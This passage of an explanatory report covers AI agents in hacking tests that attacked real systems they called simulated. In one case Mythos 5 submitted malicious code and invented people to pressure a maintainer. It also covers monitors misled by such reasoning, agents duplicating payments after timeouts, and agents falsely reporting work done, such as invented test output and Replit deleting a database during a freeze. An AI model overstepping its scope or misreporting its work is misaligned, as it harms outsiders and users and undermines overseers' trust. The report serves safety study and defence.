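Anthropic also replayed the run from two early points with altered tool results. When it added signs of a real network at the later point, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of replays, whether Anthropic added signs of a real network, signs of a fake one, or neither. In one replay, the model wrote that this looked like the real index "or a very complete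 simulation" and proceeded anyway.

A blunt notice worked better. When a tool result began with a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued its original course of action. In 22% of those replays, it instead looked for a simulated place to upload the package, which suggests that it had understood the notice but hadn't given up on uploading.

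The timing of instructions mattered as much as their wording. Shortly before a harmful action, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own work followed, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

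### An internal model tested for realism and got it wrong

The second incident involved an unreleased research model of about the same ability. It was working as intended until its target reached a 24-hour limit and the exercise automatically shut the target down. While looking for the missing target, the model found the internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real.

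The model found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighbouring computers were targets for other contestants. In replays of this stretch, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Copies that saw the evidence piece by piece judged 66% of it to indicate a real network, compared with 31% for the model during the run. This bias is milder than that of Mythos 5, but the comparison favours the research model because its figure covers only the period when it was actively reasoning about whether the network was real.

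The model broke into one neighbouring system, later recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. This was partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the name, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 57% chance of continuing past 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it could have gone on much longer. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real.

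The model had no good way to give up. In another replay, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the network was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 also had no working way to quit. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

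### Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in an exercise about a fictional company. After more than 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model wrote that the website and its users were real, but it took the company to be in scope because of the similar name and because the exercise network could reach it. Four runs targeted this company.

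When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that this was a real operating company and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it didn't have permission. The information it needed to answer correctly was already in its context, but in replays without questions it considered ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

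Anthropic also replayed the run with added text, and measured how often the model acted against the company's system:

| Text added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding unauthorised access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
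| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding text about permission had a large effect, while further proof that the company was real had almost none because the model was already treating it as real. This incident was a wrong-target error of the kind a vague instruction produces, and a better test for telling live systems from simulations would not have prevented it.

### What did the models believe?

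Anthropic's answer changed over the summer. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's explanation that the models got online through internet access left available in the test environment, not through an unknown software flaw.

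By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The September assessment withdrew the earlier claim about what Claude believed. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong statements when they rested only on what Claude said it believed, and instead used the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

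Simon Willison puts more weight on the set-up. Writing about a similar incident at AISI, he found it entirely unsurprising that models with open internet access and no hacking filters had attacked real targets (Willison, 2026). That is a good reason to lock down a test environment, and Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented its incidents. But the set-up doesn't explain why one model kept going despite evidence that made another stop.

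In Lin and colleagues' notation from the first section, an agent forms its plan from its belief state and its goal, so changing the belief should often change the action. Signs that the network was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. Either its written statements poorly reflected its belief state, or the belief had little influence on the plan. The replays can't show which explanation is right, but both rule out the idea that the model acted as it did only because it thought nobody could get hurt.

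Mythos 5's answers to questions don't fit that explanation well either. When it acknowledged a small chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it took back the admission and insisted the environment was simulated. In 7%, it stopped or reduced what it was doing. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was told that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

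Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false statements, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

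Training may partly explain why a model concludes that a live system is a simulation. Models do much of their practice on mock websites and applications, where that conclusion is correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords or paying with a colleague's card. Some of these tasks were faulty, and the intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic had also left some early exercises that taught the model to accept failure out of its final training, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

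The excuse also misled software meant to catch bad behaviour. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had its own incident in late July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

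Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 share at 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is far higher than the rate in Anthropic's own searches, but AISI's models all had a hard task and an open internet connection, which AISI had provided so that they could download tools. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits. That explains only part of the misconduct, because some of it occurred in runs with correct instructions.

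In October, AISI published the results of a replay in which Järviniemi and colleagues had the model compact its transcript into a summary just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with invented tool results. The original summary had called the project's maintainers "personas", a guess that the model would later read as fact. The researchers corrected such wording and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person, that the connection to the exercise was a coincidence, and that the attack would have real consequences.

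Adding about four of the clarifications was enough for Mythos 5 to usually reply, when asked, that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every one of 25 replays.

Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25. That is a large drop, but three failures are still troubling when the instruction is so plain. The replay is a somewhat unfair test of obedience, because the edited summary still listed the old attack plan among the next steps, and because limits normally come from the user or developer. In one of the three failures, the model noticed the contradiction and continued anyway.

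When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad reasons for saying no. The most common, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of answers, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All 15 kinds of bad reason that the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

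Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Stating limits as instructions

After its incidents, Anthropic began asking outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the system is misconfigured and does have internet access, the description misleads the model about everything it sees. The instruction still applies, and the model can obey it without knowing whether a website is real.

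The replays support this advice. Opus 4.7 ignored proof that a company was real but obeyed a note forbidding access, and most replays of Mythos 5 stopped when given an instruction, after many clarifications had failed. Similarly, for an assistant testing refunds, "Issue no refunds during this test" is safer than "You are in test mode", because it still prevents a real refund if someone has loaded the live key. But the instruction may need repeating, since the scope reminder quickly stopped working. AISI (2026) also insists that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

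### How newer models behave

Three groups of developers or testers have built simulations based on these incidents or a related one at OpenAI. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports how often a model given a hard or impossible task went beyond its authorised target.

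| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in every test that included it, and the later Claude models did much better. Which of the two OpenAI models did better depends on the test. In OpenAI's figures, Astra no longer leaves its scope at all, but in AISI's test it attacked outsiders more than four times as often as its predecessor. The tests count different things, and in 89% of AISI's runs Astra's output correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, even if they could not have harmed anyone.

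In Anthropic's exercise, every run with severe harm involved a model that called at least part of its surroundings fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of such runs, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. A simulated test can't easily show whether a model would make the same judgement about the real internet, where it would be wrong. Anthropic warns that its automated tester tries to provoke misconduct, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

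The low figures are uncertain for the opposite reason. The newer Claude models often suspected that AISI was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0% mainly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so its score isn't evidence of restraint. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have done worse with more time.

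Both organisations have asked METR, an independent evaluation group, for an outside review. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts. METR has already examined the OpenAI incident, in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to its August report, METR (2026), the agents typically came across an unsanctioned message board and then joined an attack already under way. When Anthropic staged a simplified version of that attack, none of its production models took part, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs.

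## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell whether an action took effect?

An assistant can have the right target and know that the system is live, but still not know whether its last action took effect. Suppose Dana paid 400 dollars for the lamp and a table, and the assistant's request to refund 120 dollars of that payment times out after thirty seconds.

There are several possible explanations:

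- The request got lost on the way, and Dana has received nothing.
- The service issued the refund, but its reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way, and the service will issue the refund later.
- The service did part of the work. This can happen when one tool call covers several steps, such as refunding the payment and then marking the order as refunded.
- The network delivered the request twice, and the service issued two refunds.

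Retrying is right if the request got lost, but it pays Dana 240 dollars if the service has already issued the refund or is about to. Giving up may leave her without a refund. A double delivery is even harder to catch, because the assistant usually gets a normal success message and has no reason to look further.

### A problem older than AI agents

Network engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent back a confirmation for every message it delivered. Programs found little use for these confirmations, because a computer can receive a message and crash before acting on it. The sender needs a reply from the receiving program itself, in the paper's words, "I did it", but that reply crosses the same network and can also get lost. Confirming the confirmation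 doesn't help, because the last message can always go missing. A proof from 1975 shows that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

The network can't filter out the duplicates either. It can discard an extra copy it made itself, but a program's retry looks like a new message. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that only the application can detect such a repeat. In the shop's case, two identical requests for 120 dollars could both be correct, because Dana might have bought two lamps and both arrived broken.

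### Why checking first isn't always enough

The obvious remedy is a *read-back*, a query made after an action to see whether it took effect. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built one into the harness. After an ambiguous reply, their software checks the state of the service and classifies the change as present, missing or unclear. It retries the action only if the change is missing.

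The check has to cover the whole intended result. In one of the test tasks, the agent records an invoice, and a write that stops halfway can leave a row with the amount missing. Software that only looked for a row would count this as success. For Dana, the assistant should look for a refund of 12000 cents on the right payment and make sure it belongs to this complaint and not an earlier one. In 300 simulated runs with one Gemini model, the half that used the new software produced significantly fewer duplicates and completed about as many tasks as the other half.

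Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking is enough in general. The proof compares two cases in which the assistant requests a refund from a service that has no protection against repeats, and the request times out. The request was lost in the first case and is only late in the second.

1. In the lost world, Dana gets her money only if the assistant sends the request again. An assistant that always finishes the task must therefore do so at some point, say within ten minutes.
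2. In the late world, a read-back shows no refund until the original request arrives. Up to then, the assistant sees exactly what it would see in the lost world.
3. The assistant can act only on what it sees. If the original takes longer than those ten minutes, the assistant sends the request again in the late world as well.
4. The original then arrives, and Dana gets 240 dollars.

In Li's notation, the assistant finishes the task in the lost world within a time T after the timeout, and the late request takes effect after a delay δ. The read-back also has a lag λ, the time before a finished change shows up in it. The assistant is then certain to duplicate the action whenever

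δ > T + λ

Waiting longer only raises T, and the check can still give the wrong answer if the delay is longer than that. It would help if the service guaranteed that it never acts on a request after a maximum delay Δ. The assistant could then wait for Δ + λ, check once, and trust the result. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### How an idempotency key removes the dilemma

An *idempotency key* is a unique label sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often the request arrives. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* has the developer put it in a header, a line that accompanies the request. If the shop numbers its complaints and Dana's is 5512, the refund could look like this:

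```bash
curl https://api.stripe.com/v1/refunds \
  -u "$STRIPE_SECRET_KEY:" \
  -H "Idempotency-Key: complaint-5512-refund" \
  -d charge=ch_7F2 \
  -d amount=12000
```

The following timeline shows what happens when the request gets stuck for 90 seconds and the assistant tries again in the meantime:

| Time | Event | Refunded without a key | Refunded with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assistant sends the request, which gets stuck | $0 | $0 |
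| 10:00:30 | The harness reports a timeout | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:40 | The assistant checks and finds no refund | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:45 | The assistant sends the request again, and it arrives | $120 | $120 |
| 10:01:30 | The original request arrives | $240 | $120 |

If the original payment request and the retry carry the same idempotency key and the retry arrives first, the service treats the original as a repeat and doesn't pay again. The assistant can therefore retry without first finding out whether the original request took effect.

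Li's second proposition concerns a service that acts on each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an assistant keeps sending such a service the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the action will be completed exactly once, because the key prevents duplicates and the acknowledgement confirms that the action took place.

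Real services meet these conditions only partly. The older version of Stripe's interface saves its first reply to a key and returns it to every repeat, even if that reply was a server error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that such an error can hide an operation that went through. If the assistant retries with the same key, Dana won't get a second refund, but the assistant won't find out whether she got the first. Stripe's *Error handling* therefore recommends that developers retry with the same key after a dropped connection. After a server error that leaves the outcome unknown, it recommends that they first find out what happened, for example by looking up the refund. The newer version of the interface instead tries to finish failed work when a retry arrives.

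Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the older version and 30 days in the newer one. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. At a service like that, an assistant that waits an hour for a manager's answer and then retries with the old key could charge a customer twice.

Each job should have its own key, and every attempt at the job should carry that key. Stripe's code libraries can create keys and retry automatically, which protects the retries within one call. But if the model sees the timeout and makes a second refund call, the library may treat it as a new operation and give it a new key. Stripe tells developers to create and store the key themselves when retries span separate calls or a restart. In an assistant, the harness is the natural place to store the key, because compaction can drop it from the context.

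In Mansoor and colleagues' design, the harness computes the key from the agent, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. But if Dana really did have two broken lamps, two correct refunds a minute apart could get the same key, and the service would ignore the second. A key based on the complaint number avoids this as long as each lamp has its own complaint.

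Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes another protection, an optional field in which the caller states how much of the payment the shop has already refunded. Before Dana's refund, this amount is 0 dollars. Once one request succeeds, it is 120 dollars, so a second request that still states 0 fails. If the retry succeeds first and the original request arrives late, the original fails for the same reason. The protection no longer works if the assistant responds to the error by changing the figure to 120 and trying again, which is a natural way to fix a request rejected for a wrong value.

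### LIMBO

Li, of Microsoft, built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how agents handle these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents work on ordinary tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. In each episode, a fault can affect one particular action.

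There are twelve kinds of fault. Four are timeouts, in which the request is lost, the reply is lost, the request takes effect 90 seconds late, or it takes effect 40 seconds to two hours late. Two are server errors, one of which appears even though the action was completed. In another fault, a batch stops halfway, and in another, a request arrives twice. The other four, such as a long outage, are clear errors in which the service does nothing.

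The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator, who answers truthfully after 15 minutes. At the end it submits a report and can list any operation it is unsure about. A program then compares the task with a ledger of everything the services did. It counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund.

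Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and the rest used one of three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). In the standard version, only billing charges and one social platform accept keys. LIMBO's refund tool always returns the whole payment, so repeating it does no harm. Dana's partial refund is more like LIMBO's emails and posts, because each successful call creates another one.

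### How often agents repeated an action

The table gives the share of episodes in which each model duplicated an action in the minimal harness. The first column combines lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, because in all three cases an immediate read-back can show what took effect.

| Model | A read-back could settle it | Request still in flight | Request arrived twice |
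|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li counts the first six models as frontier models. When the service had acted but its reply was lost and the request timed out, these models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they almost always checked before trying again. When they got a misleading server error instead, the rate rose to 8%. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini together duplicated the action in 18% of episodes after a timeout and 47% after a misleading error. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

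When the request was still in flight, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. They still checked whether it had taken effect, but too early. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest. In one episode, it asked the operator after a LinkedIn post timed out, and the post appeared only once. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same fault, checked the list of posts, didn't find the post and published it again. The original then went through as well, and Opus reported the task as completed.

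When a request arrived twice, the frontier models ended up with duplicates in 74% of episodes, and the weaker models did hardly any worse. The agent gets a normal success message, so even a better model has no sign of a problem to act on. Only a key attached to the first request would have prevented the duplicate.

These rates apply to episodes in which the fault occurred. Without a fault, agents never duplicated anything. The study doesn't measure how often real requests arrive late or twice, so the 56% is a poor guide to how often a real assistant would pay a bill twice. The rates also depend on Li's choice of tools. Only two of the eleven kinds of action in LIMBO that are unsafe to repeat accept a key, and Li thinks many real services accept keys for fewer.

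### Waiting for the wrong thing

In 123 late-request episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the action, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were relying on a read-back with a lag. For example, LIMBO's email service can take two minutes to show a sent message. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout would see an email that went out immediately, but it could miss one that went out 90 seconds late, which may not show up until three and a half minutes after the request.

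The frontier models duplicated fewer actions when they had no read-back to check whether an action had taken effect. When the service had acted or was about to, they duplicated 13% of actions without a read-back, compared with 28% when the read-back was up to date and 31% when it lagged. They asked the operator in 87% of episodes without a read-back, but when they had one, they checked, found nothing and treated the empty result as proof that the action hadn't taken effect, although it is weak evidence. Read-backs are still useful in the more familiar case of a lost reply, where they settle whether the action took effect.

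The instructions also made the agents more careful than they might be in ordinary use. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which few people would think to write. When Li removed the sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% when a read-back could show whether the action had taken effect, and from 58% to 71% when the request was in flight. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%.

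Users would seldom have found out about the duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because an agent can't report a double delivery it has no evidence of. After a timeout, though, the agent had received a warning and could have mentioned it.

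### Adding keys, retries and waiting

In another experiment, Li let every unsafe action accept a key and changed nothing else. Across the four models tested, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The agents readily used the keys, attaching them in 98% of episodes with a fault.

The remaining duplicates show how keys fail. Li looked at late requests that the agent resent. In 432 cases the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate, because a key on the retry can't protect an earlier request that lacks one. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. A harness could prevent this by attaching one key to each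 job and overriding any key the model writes.

Many programs automatically resend a failed request a few times by default, before anyone sees an error. When Li's test harness did this, the share of faulted episodes in which the agent completed everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because each lost reply led to a duplicate before the model could check. Stripe's libraries can avoid this problem because they attach keys to their own retries.

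Even a careful harness can increase duplicates. Li also tested a *guard*, software that checks before letting a repeated request through, attaches keys where the service accepts them, and notifies the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models, from 59% to 76%. But it also notified GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any identical retry, and the model then relied on it, although the guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in flight. In late-request episodes, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator 3% of the time instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

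Waiting worked well when the delay had a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. Agents using keys achieved 91%, because they sometimes forgot to attach one. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting five minutes succeeded in 67% of episodes, and waiting an hour succeeded in 84% but took about 50 simulated minutes per episode. Keys succeeded in 92% and took under a minute. Li chose this range of delays, and a different range would change the percentages, but any fixed wait fails when a request takes longer than the wait.

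The choice of production harness made little difference. Duplicates occurred in 27% to 30% of episodes with the three commercial or open products and 26% with the minimal harness running the same models. Li restricted all of them to the test tools and gave them the same introductory text, so harnesses in ordinary use may differ more.

All the tasks ran in simulated services. Li copied the services' rules from well-known products, but a real service can have undocumented behaviour, and a real operator may be slow or wrong. The tasks were also fairly short. In a longer job, an agent could lose the key or its record of the timeout before retrying.

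### Choosing between two keys

Agents in LIMBO did well whenever they reused the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) makes that choice harder. It gave models a single decision after a timeout in one of four software tasks, such as creating an issue on a project. The prompt included the original key, an explanation of how keys work, and a note that a check had found nothing but might be out of date. The right answer was to retry with the original key.

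Some prompts also contained a second, invalid key. In practice an unrelated key might get into the context through a log or an example. The researchers changed only the way the prompt described it, and GPT-5.6 Luna responded as follows:

| Description of the extra key | Reused the original key | Used the extra key | Left the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
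| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The words "recovery key" probably suggested that the key was for this purpose, though the researchers didn't test the cause. Three similar phrases gave much the same result, with 27 correct retries out of 120, compared with 113 for neutral descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the original key every time in the main test. The weakness appeared in one model on four invented tasks, with its reasoning switched off, but it is still a good reason to let the harness choose the key.

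The last row also shows that counting duplicates isn't enough. With the "unrelated" description, Luna caused no duplicates but left 18 of 40 jobs unfinished when it could safely have finished them.

Liu and colleagues define a justified retry more strictly than "one that turned out well". In a slightly simplified form, their rule is:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

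The symbol a is the proposed retry, o is what the assistant has seen, and c is what the service guarantees. W is the set of situations consistent with both o and c. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∀ means "for every". A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if in every situation in W the original attempt has ended for good and changed nothing. If an assistant finds no refund, retries without a key and happens to pay Dana only once, its choice was still unjustified, because an assistant with the same evidence could have paid her twice.

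An agent that declines to retry an action may well get another chance a few steps later, and it may not stay cautious. In a separate test by the same researchers, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could take many steps, the same model duplicated 65% of late requests. The two tests used different tasks and settings, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### A rule for ambiguous outcomes

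These results support a fairly simple procedure for an assistant, or preferably for the harness around it:

1. If the original request had a key that is still valid, send the same request again with the same key. If the service keeps returning a saved server error, go to the next step without making a new key.
2. Otherwise, look for the effect. If all of it is there, stop. If only part of a batch is there, the missing part still needs the checks below.
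3. If the effect isn't there and the service documents a maximum delay, wait until that delay and the read-back's lag have passed. Then look again, and send the request only if the effect is still missing.
4. If there is no documented limit, ask a person and report the outcome as uncertain.

The shop can make these steps easier in advance by having the complaint number added to each refund. Stripe lets callers attach extra labels to a refund and recommends including an identifier from their own records. Anyone checking later can then tell this refund from another one for the same amount.

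The person in step 4 needs more information than the assistant had. An employee who checks the same list of refunds a minute later may still find it empty, and could approve a retry that pays Dana twice. Stripe suggests checking its record of the request and its notifications, and contacting support before repeating an operation if its outcome can't be determined.

Asking a person also has a drawback. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* tested a related situation, in which an agent in a simulated airline service changes a booking after a necessary lookup fails. Policies that made the agent stop, hand over to a person or check again reduced such changes, but left it less able to work on its own.

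For small actions, an occasional duplicate may be cheaper than asking. If a read-back shows nothing and the chance that the request is still in flight is p, retrying has an expected cost of p × D, where D is the cost of a duplicate. Asking costs E, the value of the employee's time, so retrying is cheaper when p is below E / D. If a question costs the shop 5 dollars and a duplicate of Dana's refund costs 120 dollars, the assistant should retry only if p is below about 4%. A duplicate comment on an internal ticket might cost ten cents of someone's attention, so retrying is cheaper whatever p is. But neither the assistant nor the shop usually knows p, and for a large payment even a small error in guessing it would matter.

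## Why does an assistant believe or report that work is done when it is not?

After a timeout, an assistant at least has a warning that something may have gone wrong. Sometimes it has no doubts and is simply mistaken. The shop's assistant tells the employee that Dana has her refund, but the payment service has no record of one. This is a *false success*, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it isn't. At least four different errors can lead to it:

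- The refund call failed, and the model overlooked the error or never received one.
- The model reported a refund call that it had never written.
- The refund went through, but an employee cancelled it an hour later.
- The refund was waiting for a manager's approval, and compaction dropped that fact from the context.

The employee reads the same sentence in all four cases.

### Moving files into a folder that didn't exist

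In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells the incident from Gupta's own account, which is no longer online. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time.

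On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. With invented file names, the commands might look like this, where `/y` means "overwrite without asking":

```bat
mkdir archive
move /y lamps.txt archive
move /y orders.txt archive
move /y prices.txt archive
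```

| After moving | If `archive` is a folder | If `archive` doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| `lamps.txt` | The folder holds one file | The file is now called `archive` |
| `orders.txt` | The folder holds two files | This file replaces the first one |
| `prices.txt` | The folder holds three files | Only the contents of `prices.txt` survive |

The agent then listed the original folder, found no files in it and declared this stage complete. But that folder would have been empty whether the files had moved successfully or nearly all been lost. Listing the destination folder would have shown which had happened. A commenter on Slashdot pointed out that a backslash after the destination folder's name would have made Windows return an error instead of renaming the file.

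When Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed, because all it had to go on was its own incorrect record of what it had done.

It isn't clear whether the first failure produced an error message. According to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gemini later suggested that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently. If so, the agent took the absence of a warning as a sign of success. Li's experiments showed that the best models of late 2026 nearly always check after a timeout, but a command that fails silently gives them no reason to check.

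### Reporting steps that never ran

A user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported a clearer case of an agent inventing results in *Antigravity bug* (2026). After the user clicked "Accept all" to approve a set of new files, the agent reported that it had added them and that the tests had passed, and it included the test output. None of the files was on the disk, and the user concluded that no real test had run. The agent later said that it had mistaken a shadow copy of the file system for the real one and had made up the output.

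This is a single user's report, and the harness may have caused the first half of the problem by failing to save the files. The agent's explanation, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weak evidence because it came after the fact.

The best-known case involves Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) collects his posts about it. According to Lemkin, the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, lied about a test, and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

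The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent said afterwards that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. An empty result can mean that the data is gone, that the query is wrong, or that there was nothing to find. Ars Technica suggests that the agent may have deleted the database while trying to fix a problem it thought it saw.

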